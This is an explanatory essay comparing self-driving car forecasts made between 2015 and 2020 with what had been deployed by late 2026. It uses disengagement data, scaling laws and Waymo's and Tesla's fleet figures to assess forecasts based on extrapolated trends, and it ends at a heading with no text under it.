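# Missed self-driving timelines and what they imply for AI forecasts based on scaling

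## What are driverless cars and scaling-based forecasts?

A driverless car drives on public roads with nobody inside responsible for taking over. Between 2015 and 2020, executives and analysts gave many dates by which such cars would be common. Nearly all of those dates were missed, although driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities. A scaling-based forecast extends a trend in an AI system's data, computing power or test scores to predict when the system will do some job without people. Forecasts about language models and robots often take this form. Most of them can't be checked yet because their dates are still in the future, but the forecasts about cars are old enough to check.

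### Who is driving

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, numbered 0 to 5. The main distinction is whether the person counts as driving. Under SAE's one-page chart, *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), a person is driving at levels 0 to 2, even with their feet off the pedals, but not at levels 3 to 5, even if they are in the driver's seat.

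Level 2 is driver assistance, in which software steers and brakes while a human watches the road and stands ready to take over. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*, a trade association's guide, gives the example of traffic jam assist, which keeps the car in its lane and at a safe distance on a congested freeway. Level 3 is an awkward middle case in which the car drives itself but can prompt the human to take over. Level 4 is driverless operation within limits, and SAE's example is a local driverless taxi, which may have no steering wheel. Level 5 is driverless operation everywhere and in all conditions.

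A Level 2 car and a Level 4 car may look identical for an hour on a good road, but only the Level 2 car relies on a driver to catch its mistakes. A system that makes one serious error every thousand miles (an invented figure) could be a convenience to an attentive driver, but it would be dangerous with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the gradual improvement of driver assistance into full autonomy as a "false summit". Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has an interest in that view because it sells a purpose-built Level 4 service, but the same error rate is more dangerous without a driver regardless of who points it out.

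The term "self-driving car" has also changed meaning. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) recalls in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that people first pictured a family car that nobody needed to drive, and now mean a taxi service without drivers. Anyone scoring an old forecast has to work out which of these the forecaster meant.

A Level 4 car can drive itself only within its operating domain, which is the set of places, roads, speeds and weather conditions permitted for it. In April 2026, for example, California adopted rules that let companies apply to run driverless heavy trucks. The rules bar these trucks from local roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, unless the road lies on a direct route between sites such as freight depots and fuel stations. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) justifies this restriction by citing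 the complexity of residential streets, school zones and city centres. Operating domains complicate forecasts because a company can reach driverless operation sooner by choosing an easier domain.

Disengagements happen during testing, when a trained human still sits at the wheel. Under a rule in the California Code of Regulations that has since been replaced, a disengagement occurred when the system detected a failure of its own technology or when safety required the test driver to take control immediately. For example, a test car might reach a construction zone, fail to work out which lane is open, and leave the driver to steer through. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, reviewed the companies' early filings and identified construction zones and overhanging branches as sources of trouble. The number of disengagements is a poor measure of safety because a nervous test driver who takes over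 early adds to it just as a real malfunction does. The California DMV dropped disengagement reports, saying they "did not provide meaningful safety insights", and now asks about takeovers that follow a system failure.

Driverless cars can still get human help after the test driver is removed. In remote assistance, staff elsewhere answer the car's queries or suggest a path when the software is uncertain. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares this to phoning a friend. CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) explains that SAE distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving, in which a distant human takes over the whole driving task. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43 cars, and the software could reject their advice.

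On 20 December 2025, during a power cut in San Francisco, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights. The company's software treats a dark light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sends a request for a human to confirm. Waymo's explanation, quoted by Brooks, is that a spike in these requests delayed the answers, which added to congestion on streets that were already overwhelmed.

Whether such a car is driverless at that moment is disputed. Phil Koopman suggests in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that a car asking for remote assistance arguably drops to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds and then returns to Level 4. Waymo answers that its staff advise and the software decides. The blackout gives some support to Koopman's argument, because a car that waits at a junction until a person replies depends on that person, whoever formally decides. It still depends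 on people much less than a Level 2 car does, since a Level 2 car needs someone watching all the time.

### How the software drives

Driving software repeatedly does three jobs. It turns sensor readings into a picture of the road and the vehicles and people nearby (perception), predicts where those vehicles and people will go in the next several seconds, and plans a path, which a control layer converts into steering, throttle and braking. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the classical design as a pipeline with a separate module for each job, often supported by a detailed map. Engineers could test and replace the modules one at a time, but *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the interfaces between them as brittle, because a perception module could score well at detecting objects and still discard information that the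 planner needed. Developers have since moved towards fewer and larger models that learn from data. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system that uses learned models for all three jobs. They combine camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) readings, predict what other road users will do, and generate the car's path. A separate layer then checks each proposed path and can block one that breaks a physical limit or a traffic law.

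### From a curve to a date

With so much of the system learned from data, it is natural to ask how much better it gets with more. A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates a model's average error to the inputs of its training. In its simplest form it is

error = c·N^(−β)

Here N is the quantity of input, which may be the number of training examples, the size of the model or the compute (the amount of arithmetic used in training). The constant c depends on the task and the design of the model, and the exponent β determines how steeply the error falls as N grows.

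If the scaling exponent β is 0.3, a model that mislabels 8% of images after training on one million examples will mislabel about 4% after ten million, 2% after a hundred million, and 1% after a billion. Each halving takes ten times as much data as the one before. A tenfold cut in error, which engineers call a "nine", takes about 2,000 times as much data.

The exponent in this example is realistic for some tasks. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues trained models on increasingly large subsets of datasets from four fields. They found exponents of about 0.3 for image classification and speech recognition, but only 0.06 to 0.09 for language models. With the exponent of 0.066 they measured for word prediction, ten times the data lowers the average error by about 14%. Better model designs reduced c but did not change β. The researchers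 expected every curve to eventually flatten at an irreducible error, because the data contain mistakes and some outcomes cannot be predicted, but they had not yet reached that floor on a real task.

Nothing in the formula is a date, and nothing in it is a job. A forecaster who wants to get from the curve to "cars will drive themselves by such a year" has to rely on a chain with five links:

1. The inputs (data, model size, compute) keep growing.
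2. Average error falls as they grow.
3. The system comes to do the task reliably.
4. Its developers demonstrate that reliability to others.
5. Companies deploy it widely.

Any one of these links can fail while the rest hold. Because the probabilities multiply, a forecaster who gives each link an 80% chance of holding on schedule, provided the earlier ones have held, should give the whole chain about a 33% chance. Driving is a useful case because separate records exist for each link, from training runs to permits and passenger counts, so readers can see which ones failed.

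Training data is harder to increase for driving than for language, because language models could use text already on the internet, while driving has to be recorded on the road. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, a Waymo study by Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), used 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. At the same compute budget, the best model for the study's task was about fifty times smaller than the best language model. The researchers suspect that driving models need more data to capture the less common ways people drive.

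Average error in the Waymo study fell roughly as a power law in compute, but a curve that levels off at a constant fits the data much better than one that keeps falling. Baniodeh and colleagues don't settle the cause. The constant may reflect the real unpredictability of traffic, or it may come from the limited dataset, from repeated passes over the same examples, or from details lost before the data reached the model. The cause matters for forecasting because better data could lower the constant in every case except the first. Waymo published this curve in 2025, so the people who set the missed dates cannot have relied on it.

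It is less certain that lower error leads to reliable driving. Error in these studies typically measures how closely a model reproduces a human driver's recorded path. Researchers call this an open-loop test because the model's choices don't affect its next input. On the road they do, so a car that drifts slightly to one side encounters a view that was rare in its training data. Its next choice is then worse, and the mistakes can compound until it leaves its route or hits something. For this reason, Guan and colleagues regard a close match to recorded paths as limited evidence of safe driving.

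A closed-loop simulation, in which each action changes the scene, is a better test, and there the findings are mixed:

- Baniodeh and colleagues found that failures in 30-second simulated drives fell with training compute, again towards a floor.
- *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports a very close power-law fit for path error, yet simulated driving did not go on improving indefinitely as the data grew.
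- In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), the gains for a model trained to imitate recorded driving levelled off after about 20,000 scenes.

The Waymo result deserves the most weight because the team varied the scale of a single design and held the rest as steady as it could. But the team counted a drive as failed if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had, so a falling failure count is encouraging but is not a crash rate. None of the three studies justifies extending a straight line to zero failures.

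Even if a car becomes reliable, someone still has to produce evidence that it is. Engineers call this validation, as distinct from making the system safe. California's permit rules separate the two. Under the rules described in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, and only then apply to run a commercial service. Each testing phase requires 50,000 miles for ordinary cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks. The company must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the hardware, the software and the operations around them are safe.

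Permission to run a service is still some way from widespread use. Brooks argues that research ideas, hype and large-scale deployment move at very different speeds, and that people go wrong by assuming they all move at the same one. Deployment can be quick once it starts. Oh (2026), in *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*, reports that the company's weekly rides grew from 50,000 in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026. The 500,000 rides took place in about ten cities.

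## What was predicted, and what had happened by each date?

In December 2015 Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, told *Fortune*, "I think we will have complete autonomy in approximately two years" (Electrek, 2015). *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years* (Korosec, 2015) describes the goal as a car that can drive itself in any condition and on any road, or SAE Level 5.

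According to Carscoops, Musk thought regulators might need another 12 months after the car was ready, and more than five years in some places. His date was for when the system would work, not for when people would be using it everywhere, so the absence of driverless Teslas at the end of 2017 doesn't refute him by itself. Tesla's later conduct does refute him, because the company still put a safety monitor in the cars when it opened a taxi service in Austin in June 2025.

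In October 2015 Musk had said three years, and two months later he said two, which brought the deadline forward by about ten months. Electrek reports that in the October talk he said progress in AI is accelerating if your predictions come closer each year. This measure only works if the predictions are good. Fortune (2016) reports that he repeated the two-year timeline in June 2016.

### The forecasts and their outcomes

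Many others made forecasts besides Musk, and a Gizmodo retrospective collects those by Lyft, Baidu, Business Insider, Honda and the consulting firm McKinsey. The other forecasters in the table also made their claims publicly: Chris Urmson in a TED talk, Anthony Foxx in a newspaper interview, Ford and Waymo in company announcements, and General Motors (GM) in a presentation to investors.

| Speaker | Date of statement | Claim | Deadline | Outcome |
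|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Urmson, head of Google's self-driving project (later Waymo) | March 2015 | His team aimed to ensure that his 11-year-old son would never need a driving licence | Late 2019 | Missed |
| Anthony Foxx, US Transportation Secretary | September 2015 | Driverless cars in use all over the world | 2025 | Missed on a plain reading; services ran in a limited number of cities |
| Wang Jin, Baidu | 2015 | Baidu selling driverless cars to Chinese consumers | 2020 | Missed |
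| Elon Musk, Tesla | December 2015 | "Complete autonomy" | End of 2017 | Missed |
| Ford | August 2016 | A high-volume ride-hailing car with no steering wheel | 2021 | Missed |
| John Zimmer, president of Lyft | September 2016 | Most Lyft rides in fully autonomous cars | 2021 | Missed |
| John Zimmer | September 2016 | Private car ownership all but over in major US cities | 2025 | Missed |
| Elon Musk | October 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | Missed |
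| Business Insider | 2016 | 10 million self-driving cars on the road, some of them only partly autonomous | 2020 | Hard to score |
| Honda | 2017 | A Level 3 car on the market | 2020 | Three months late |
| McKinsey | 2017 | Level 4 cars will probably appear, in limited areas and uses | 2022 | Met |
| GM, owner of Cruise | November 2017 | A driverless taxi service in dense cities | 2019 | About two years late |
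| Waymo | March and May 2018 | Orders for up to 20,000 Jaguars and up to 62,000 Chrysler minivans | Early 2020s | At least 3,800 cars in September 2026 |
| Elon Musk | April 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road | End of 2020 | Missed |

Most of the predictions missed by a wide margin. Zimmer predicted that more than half of Lyft's rides would take place in driverless cars by September 2021. At that point, the only public driverless service in an American city was Waymo's, which covered part of the Phoenix area. Musk predicted a million robotaxis by the end of 2020, and Tesla had none. GM came closer, since Cruise opened driverless rides to the public in San Francisco in early 2022, although GM later shut the service down.

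Both figures for Waymo's vehicle orders were maximums, so they are weaker evidence of a financial commitment than firm orders would be. Brooks reports that in May 2025 Waymo had 1,500 Jaguars, had stopped taking deliveries from Jaguar and was building another 2,000 with the supplier Magna. Waymo's whole fleet in September 2026 amounts to less than 5% of the 82,000 vehicles it had talked about eight years earlier.

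The score for Business Insider's forecast depends partly on definitions. Its figure of 10 million cars included some that were not fully autonomous, so a generous scorer could count cars with driver assistance. The site also expected 2019 to bring the first cars that could handle "the entire range of on-road scenarios" without a driver. That did not happen, and nobody sells such a car today.

Honda did much better. It said in 2017 that it would have a Level 3 car on the market by 2020, and it released one, a version of its Legend saloon, in March 2021. Honda was forecasting its own modest product, and it leased only 100 of the cars, all in Japan. McKinsey's forecast is more impressive because it concerned Level 4. The firm expected Level 4 cars to appear within five years, for particular uses in particular places, and warned that validation might take years. By 2022 Waymo was giving the public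 driverless rides in Phoenix and San Francisco.

Forecasts that driverless cars would exist by the early 2020s were reasonable, but forecasts of how many there would be and how widely they would operate were far less accurate.

### Brooks's twenty predictions

A list assembled years later, like the table above, tends to overrepresent spectacular misses because people remember them. Brooks's tally is less prone to this bias because he collected the predictions in 2017, before most of the deadlines arrived. Of the twenty predictions, all by senior executives, eighteen had fallen due by the end of 2025, and Brooks counts none of those as met, either on time or late.

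All eighteen predictions missed, but the errors may not be independent. The executives worked in one industry, competed for the same investors and engineers, and heard one another's announcements, so they may have shared a single mistaken belief about how hard driving was. The eighteen misses are therefore strong evidence that the industry got its dates wrong, but weaker evidence about how often confident technology forecasts fail in general.

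Brooks also scores strictly, and doesn't count a service as driverless if people help the cars remotely. After Cruise admitted that staff intervened a few percent of the time, he wrote of its San Francisco service, "THIS IS NOT DRIVERLESS", and he assumed the same of Waymo. He applies this standard to his own forecasts too. In 2018 he predicted that a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points would come no earlier than 2032. He concedes that Waymo now offers something in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years before that date, but he withholds full credit because of the remote help he assumes it uses.

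Waymo's cars in California made 161,824 remote assistance stops over 33.3 million miles in the third quarter of 2026, according to state regulator figures reported in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. That is one stop in about 200 miles, or four for every hundred rides, though it still adds up to some 1,760 stops a day in one state. The count covers only stops, so it may leave out questions that staff answered while the car kept moving. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the belief, which Brooks described in January 2026, that humans helped every few miles.

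If a car with remote assistance counts as driverless, some of Brooks's entries would change from "never happened" to "happened late", but probably few would change to "happened on time". Waymo opened its first driverless service to the general public, a small one in the suburbs of Phoenix, in October 2020.

### Driverless service in late 2026

Waymo is by far the largest American operator. Hong (2026), in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*, counts 15 US cities in October 2026 and another 15 that the company lists as next. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, gives 13 operating areas in November. The counts probably differ because the two sources draw boundaries differently. For instance, the San Francisco Bay Area is one operating area, but two cities if San José counts separately.

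Waymo's recent promises have held up better than those of the 2010s. It said it would add Austin and Atlanta in 2025, and it did. At the start of 2026, Brooks recorded that Waymo planned to add five more cities that year, and by March it had reached about ten in all. A larger plan is in more doubt. According to Hong, Waymo raised $16 billion in February and expected the funding to support launches in over 20 new cities by the end of 2026, London and Tokyo among them. It was serving six metropolitan areas at the time and had added about nine by late October.

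Waymo does not publish its exact fleet size. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, relays figures compiled by Bloomberg that add up to at least 3,800 cars on 1 September. The distribution is very uneven:

- The San Francisco area has more than 1,200 cars, Los Angeles more than 900 and Phoenix more than 500.
- Austin has more than 300, and Atlanta and Miami more than 200 each.
- Denver, San Diego, Tampa and San Antonio each have only dozens.

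CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June, which supports the total. A list of 15 cities makes the service look more widespread than it is, since more than two-thirds of the cars are in three places.

Waymo's figure of 500,000 paid rides a week dates from March, though UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* still repeated it in December. The current figure is probably higher. Hubbard reports that in September Waymo completed about 357,000 rides a week in California alone. California had roughly 55% of the fleet, so if cars elsewhere were equally busy, the national total would be about 650,000 a week, though cars in newly opened cities may well be less busy.

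Herger's estimate is much larger, at about four million rides a month, or over 900,000 a week. He starts from 1.4 million monthly rides in the Bay Area and scales up by fleet size. But Hubbard's data imply that all of California averaged less than 1.3 million a month in July and August. The 1.4 million looks like a statewide figure misattributed to the Bay Area, so scaling it up would overstate the total.

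Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without anyone at the wheel by the end of June 2026, and they add about 50 million each quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At that rate, the total was around 320 million by the end of September.

The service can also shrink. Waymo halted freeway rides in May after its cars mishandled construction zones, and resumed them gradually from the end of July. California rides fell to an average of about 288,000 a week in July and August before September's record. On 11 November, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after three of its cars drove into a construction zone and another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that the company then stopped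 freeway rides in all five markets that had them. The country's largest driverless service still runs on ordinary streets, but its operating domain was smaller in late November than at the start of the month.

#### Tesla

Tesla's robotaxi service began in Austin in June 2025 with safety monitors in the cars. UA.News' *Tesla launches robotaxi service in San Antonio* dates their removal to January 2026, though it seems to have been gradual. In August, Bonk's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026) still described a fully unsupervised Austin fleet as new and uncertain. By early November, Tesla was running cars without monitors in seven cities (Austin, Dallas, Fort Worth, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa), according to *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Tesla opened in San Antonio a week later without specifying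 whether those cars would carry safety staff. Its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area have human drivers because it lacks the permits for driverless passenger service in California.

Counting registered cars can overstate the size of this service, because a registered car need not be carrying passengers. Teslarati's *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) reports that on 17 November Tesla had 1,507 vehicles on the Texas register of driverless cars, ahead of Waymo's 1,321. Yet Herger puts Waymo's fleet in its four Texas cities at only about 500 cars in September, far below its number on the register two months later. Miles driven are a better measure. Tesla announced nearly two million unsupervised miles by the end of September, which Waymo's fleet covers in under four days.

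Private owners are still waiting for what Musk described in 2015. In 2019 he called it "financially insane" to buy any car other than a Tesla. UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* reports that Tesla may let customers' cars drive unsupervised in the second quarter of 2027, but only inside the zones of its own taxi service. Tesla has told some owners who paid for the software years ago that the older computer in their cars cannot support unsupervised driving. It has also begun inviting selected customers to buy the Cybercab, its two-seat model without a steering wheel, and was aiming to deliver the first ones in December 2026.

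#### Zoox and the Chinese operators

Amazon's Zoox was a distant second to Waymo when Brooks surveyed the field in January 2026. It offered free rides to approved applicants in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco, in vehicles without steering wheels.

China has services closer in scale to Waymo's. Baidu reported more than 250,000 fully driverless rides a week for October 2025, about half of what Waymo reported five months later. Baidu did build a large driverless business, but it was a taxi service, and it came years after the date Wang Jin gave for selling driverless cars to consumers.

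### How far this is from widespread use

Americans drive roughly 3.3 trillion miles a year, according to the Federal Highway Administration. Waymo drives 50 million miles a quarter, or 200 million a year, which is about one mile in every 16,500. Its share of useful driving is smaller. Hubbard reports that in California, 47.9% of Waymo's miles in the third quarter of 2026 had no rider in the car, up from 41.1% the quarter before. Human taxi drivers also cover empty miles, but most American driving is done by people taking themselves somewhere.

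Ride-hailing is a fairer comparison because it is Waymo's business. Lyft, the smaller of the two big American companies, provided about 830 million rides in 2024, or about 16 million a week. Waymo's 500,000 weekly rides are about 3% of that. This share is no longer negligible, and it must be much higher in the three metropolitan areas where most of Waymo's cars are. But at Lyft's 2024 volume, Zimmer's forecast would require more than eight million of Lyft's weekly rides to be driverless.

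### How late were the cars?

The forecasters did not all predict the same event, so the length of the delay depends on whether the event is the first public service, service in many cities, or a noticeable share of all trips.

**The first public driverless service.** If we use October 2020 as the date, the industry was nearly three years behind Musk's 2017 deadline, less than a year behind GM's 2019 deadline, and ahead of Ford's 2021 date. These are the most favorable figures available, because they credit each forecaster with Waymo's work. If each company has to deliver its own product, GM was about two years late, Tesla was eight years late (from the end of 2017 to January 2026), and Ford never delivered. Even eight years understates Tesla's delay, because Musk was talking about driving on any road in any condition. Brooks notes that nobody yet claims to have reached that standard, known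 as Level 5.

**Service in ten cities.** Waymo went from five cities at the end of 2025 to about ten by March 2026. Few early forecasters named a number of cities, so their deadlines must be inferred from what their claims required. Lyft's prediction that most of its rides would be in driverless cars by September 2021 required service in far more than ten cities, as did Tesla's prediction of a million robotaxis by the end of 2020. Waymo reached the milestone four and a half years after Lyft's date and just over five years after Tesla's. Brooks correctly predicted that it would happen no earlier than 2025.

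Self-driving cars have not yet reached **a noticeable share of all trips**, so the full delay is unknown. They are already more than five years past Zimmer's 2021 deadline.

Suppose that "noticeable" means 1% of American driving, a far weaker standard than Zimmer's. To reach it, Waymo would need to drive 33 billion miles a year, about 165 times its present rate. Its weekly rides grew tenfold in the 22 months to March 2026, doubling every six or seven months. If its mileage grew at that pace, Waymo would reach 1% around the end of 2030. But growth in California has been slower. Rides there in September 2026 were 50% higher than a year earlier, and only about 8% above the previous weekly peak in April. At 50% a year, Waymo would not reach 1% until about 2039.

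Both dates are based on Waymo's actual growth rates, and they are more than eight years apart. Either rate may mislead, the faster because Waymo was starting from a small base and opening new cities, and the slower because it covers a single state in a year when Waymo had to stop using freeways for over two months. Other operators could also bring the date forward. Measured from 2021, the delay in reaching this modest share would be about nine years at the faster rate and about eighteen at the slower.

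## Did measured progress support the predicted dates?

The missed dates are evidence against scaling-based forecasts only if the forecasters derived them by extending a measured trend, and hardly any did. Of the fourteen forecasts in the table above, only GM's came with a public claim that the date followed from a rate of improvement. GM's president gave no figure for that rate in the remarks the press quoted.

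### What the forecasters relied on

Some dates had little to do with the technology. Chris Urmson's deadline of late 2019 was roughly when his son would be old enough to drive. Ford's and Honda's dates came from product plans. A carmaker picks the year for a new model and arranges its suppliers around it, which works when its engineers already know how to build the car. Honda's engineers more or less knew how, but when Ford chose 2021 for a car without a steering wheel, nobody had run a driverless service for the public.

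Demonstrations probably made such plans look safer than they were. WonderHowTo's *2016 Disengagement Reports Show Waymo Absolutely Crushing the Competition* (2017) praised Cruise for a "remarkable" recent display of Level 4 driving. In November 2016, Cruise's test cars had about one disengagement every 380 miles. If disengagements come at random at that rate, a car will finish 97% of its ten-mile drives without one, so it could look ready in a video. But WonderHowTo reported that the average American driver crashes once every 165,000 miles, and the cars needed a human to take over about 400 times as often as that.

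Progress in image recognition also encouraged people. Brooks recalls that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, "unexpectedly crushed" many older approaches to computer vision in about 2012. A self-driving car must reliably tell a pedestrian from a post, so this removed an obstacle. But perception is only one of driving software's three jobs, and better image classification doesn't show how long the other two will take.

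Musk came closest to making a scaling argument. He argued that Tesla's customers would drive far more miles than any company's test fleet, and that the data from their cars would bring autonomy. More data does lower average error, as Hestness and colleagues measured in 2017. But Musk's argument lacked a curve relating miles of data to failures on the road, so it supports only the first link in the chain from inputs to deployment, the growth of the inputs. In 2016, Tesla described software validation and regulatory approval as the remaining conditions for self-driving. Nine years later, it had a very large fleet of customer cars but still put safety monitors in its first taxis.

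Companies also had a financial stake in these dates. Barra (2018), in *Deutsche Bank Global Auto Industry Conference*, a set of slides for investors, listed "commercialization by 2019" among GM's advantages in self-driving cars. Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, argued on a later slide that the company's position in "future mobility" should raise the value investors put on its shares. That gave GM a reason to name an early date, though it doesn't show that anyone there disbelieved it. The slides also included a 2018 budget of about $1 billion for Cruise and autonomous vehicles.

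### GM's forecast

In November 2017, GM president Dan Ammann told investors that if GM continued at its current rate of change, it would be ready to deploy self-driving cars "in large scale, in the most complex environments, in 2019", according to CGTN's *GM plans large-scale launch of self-driving cars in US in 2019*. SupplyChainBrain reports that GM pointed to "exponential levels of improvement" over the previous 18 months. But Ammann called safety the deciding factor in when GM could remove the driver, according to Fortune (2017).

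It isn't clear which measure Ammann had in mind, but GM could have been looking at Cruise's disengagement rate, which had fallen steeply. IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* (2017) reports that Cruise went from over 500 disengagements per 1,000 miles in June 2015 to under 3 in September 2016. The average distance between disengagements therefore grew about 170-fold in fifteen months, doubling about every two months. Extending that trend would have given 500,000 miles between disengagements by the middle of 2018, which would have made Ammann's 2019 date look cautious.

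Cruise averaged 28,520 miles between disengagements in 2020. That distance had doubled every seven or eight months since September 2016, compared with every two months earlier. The early pace was partly a result of sparse data, because Cruise drove less than five miles in California in June 2015 and the starting rate therefore rests on two or three disengagements. New projects also tend to improve quickly at first because engineers can easily find and fix the initial faults.

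GM's forecast is therefore the only executive prediction in the table that resembles a scaling-based forecast. It failed, as Cruise opened to the public about two years late and never reached large scale, but one failure is weak evidence against such forecasts. The misses by Musk, Zimmer and Ford are good evidence against trusting confident executives, but they don't show whether a carefully measured trend would have done better.

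### Extending Waymo's curve

Waymo's record is a better test because the company tested for longer and drove many more miles. Consumer Watchdog puts Google's 2015 rate at 0.8 disengagements per 1,000 miles, or one every 1,250 miles. WonderHowTo reports 124 disengagements in 635,868 miles for 2016. The next two figures come from Waymo (2019), and the 2020 figure comes from Crowe (2021), *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*.

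| Reporting year | Miles per disengagement in California | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,250 | |
| 2016 | 5,128 | 4.1 times better |
| 2017 | 5,595 | 9% better |
| 2018 | 11,017 | 2.0 times better |
| 2020 | 29,945 | 2.7 times better over two years |

Over the five years, the distance between disengagements grew 24-fold, which works out at a doubling about every 13 months. To turn this into a date, a forecaster needs a threshold at which the car no longer needs a driver:

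time to threshold = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ current value)

If the threshold is 500,000 miles, Waymo's 2020 figure would have to double 4.06 times to reach it, which would take 53 months at 13.1 months per doubling. The reporting year ended in November 2020, so Waymo would reach the threshold in spring 2025.

However, the data don't justify choosing 500,000 miles over other thresholds. A forecaster could instead use WonderHowTo's figure of one crash per 165,000 miles, or its figure of one per 80,000 miles, which allows for unreported crashes. A stricter forecaster could use the average distance between deaths on American roads, roughly 100 million miles. The table below gives the date for each threshold at three rates of improvement taken from Waymo's record.

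| Threshold (miles per disengagement) | At the 2015–16 rate, starting from 2016 | At the 2015–20 rate, starting from 2020 | At the 2016–20 rate, starting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 2018 | 2022 | 2023 |
| 165,000 | 2019 | 2023 | 2024 |
| 500,000 | 2020 | 2025 | 2027 |
| 100 million | 2024 | 2033 | 2039 |

At the five-year rate, choosing parity with humans on deaths rather than on crashes as the threshold moves the date by eleven years. The forecaster has to make that choice, because it can't be derived from the curve. Small errors in a threshold hardly matter, since using 80 million miles instead of 100 million brings the date forward by only about four months.

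The starting year also matters. Dropping 2015 from the series lengthens the doubling time from 13 months to 19. A forecaster who extrapolated only the 9% gain from 2016 to 2017 would have predicted reaching 500,000 miles in about 50 years. A year earlier, extrapolating the change from 2015 to 2016 would have given a date of 2020.

In early 2017, WonderHowTo projected that if Waymo kept improving fourfold each year, it would reach one disengagement per 330,000 miles within three years, twice the distance between human crashes. The site called this projection "highly speculative". In 2020, a year after that period ended, Waymo drove about one-eleventh as many miles per disengagement as projected.

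Waymo also removed the driver before its curve reached any of these thresholds. It opened its public driverless service in the Phoenix suburbs in October 2020, when its cars in California were averaging just under 30,000 miles between disengagements. The two places have different roads, so the California figure may understate how well the cars drove in Phoenix. Still, a forecaster who assumed Waymo would wait until its disengagements were as rare as human crashes would have predicted the first service too late. The forecaster also could not have used this measure to predict how many cities would follow, because that depends on much besides the error rate.

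### Why disengagements are a poor measure of safety

The thresholds above equate disengagements with crashes, but a disengagement usually isn't one. WonderHowTo's industry source explained that developers replay disengagements in simulation to see what would have happened without the driver's intervention, and that in many cases the car would not have crashed. A safety forecast needs the number of takeovers that prevented something serious, but only the developer knows that number, and the annual totals don't include it.

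Even the totals rest on small numbers. Waymo had 63 disengagements in 2017, and The Robot Report (2018) lists the causes of most of them:

- "unwanted maneuvers" by the car (19)
- errors of perception (16)
- hardware faults (13)
- software faults (9)

About a fifth of the disengagements were hardware faults, which more training data would not have prevented. With only 124 disengagements in 2016 and 63 in 2017, luck alone could account for the 9% gain in miles per disengagement between those years. Luck matters even more over shorter periods. In November 2017, Waymo's cars drove 30,517 miles with a single disengagement, close to their average rate for all of 2020.

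The figures also depend on where a company chooses to drive. Electronic Design's *California releases report on Waymo autonomous-vehicle disengagements* (2017) notes that most of Waymo's California miles in 2016 were on surface streets in and around Mountain View. Cruise was testing in San Francisco. If a company moves to harder streets, its score can fall even while its software improves. According to the California DMV, companies did not have to report testing in other states, on private tracks or in simulation. This gap is serious for Waymo because it cut its California driving from about 636,000 miles in 2016 to 352,000 in 2017 as it prepared to launch in Phoenix.

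Apple's reports show most clearly why a trend in these numbers can mislead. VentureBeat reports that Apple had a disengagement about every 1.1 miles in 2018 and about every 118 miles in 2019 (64 in 7,544 miles). The rate improved about a hundredfold in one year, far faster than Waymo's ever did. But Apple's cars drove less than a tenth as far in 2019 as in 2018, and the company never brought a driverless car to market.

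Waymo and Cruise both rejected disengagements as a measure. Claims Journal's *California Releases Autonomous Mileage Reports Car Makers Love to Hate* (2020) quotes Waymo as saying that the measure gives no "relevant insights" into what its system can do. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's founder, called it "a myth" that disengagements give a meaningful signal of readiness for commercial use. The two companies had the best scores of any company the following year, so they weren't simply making excuses for poor results. GM Authority (2020) reports that Vogt did acknowledge that the data gave the public some sense of what was happening on the roads.

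Outsiders used disengagement figures because they had little other data. Piekniewski (2019), in *Autonomous vehicle safety myths and facts, 2019 update*, plotted disengagements against human crashes and deaths each year and concluded that the cars were far from ready. He defended this as "the only comparison we have" but warned that the cars' true safety might be somewhat better or significantly worse than his charts implied, and a forecast based on the same data has the same uncertainty.

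### A better curve, and still no date

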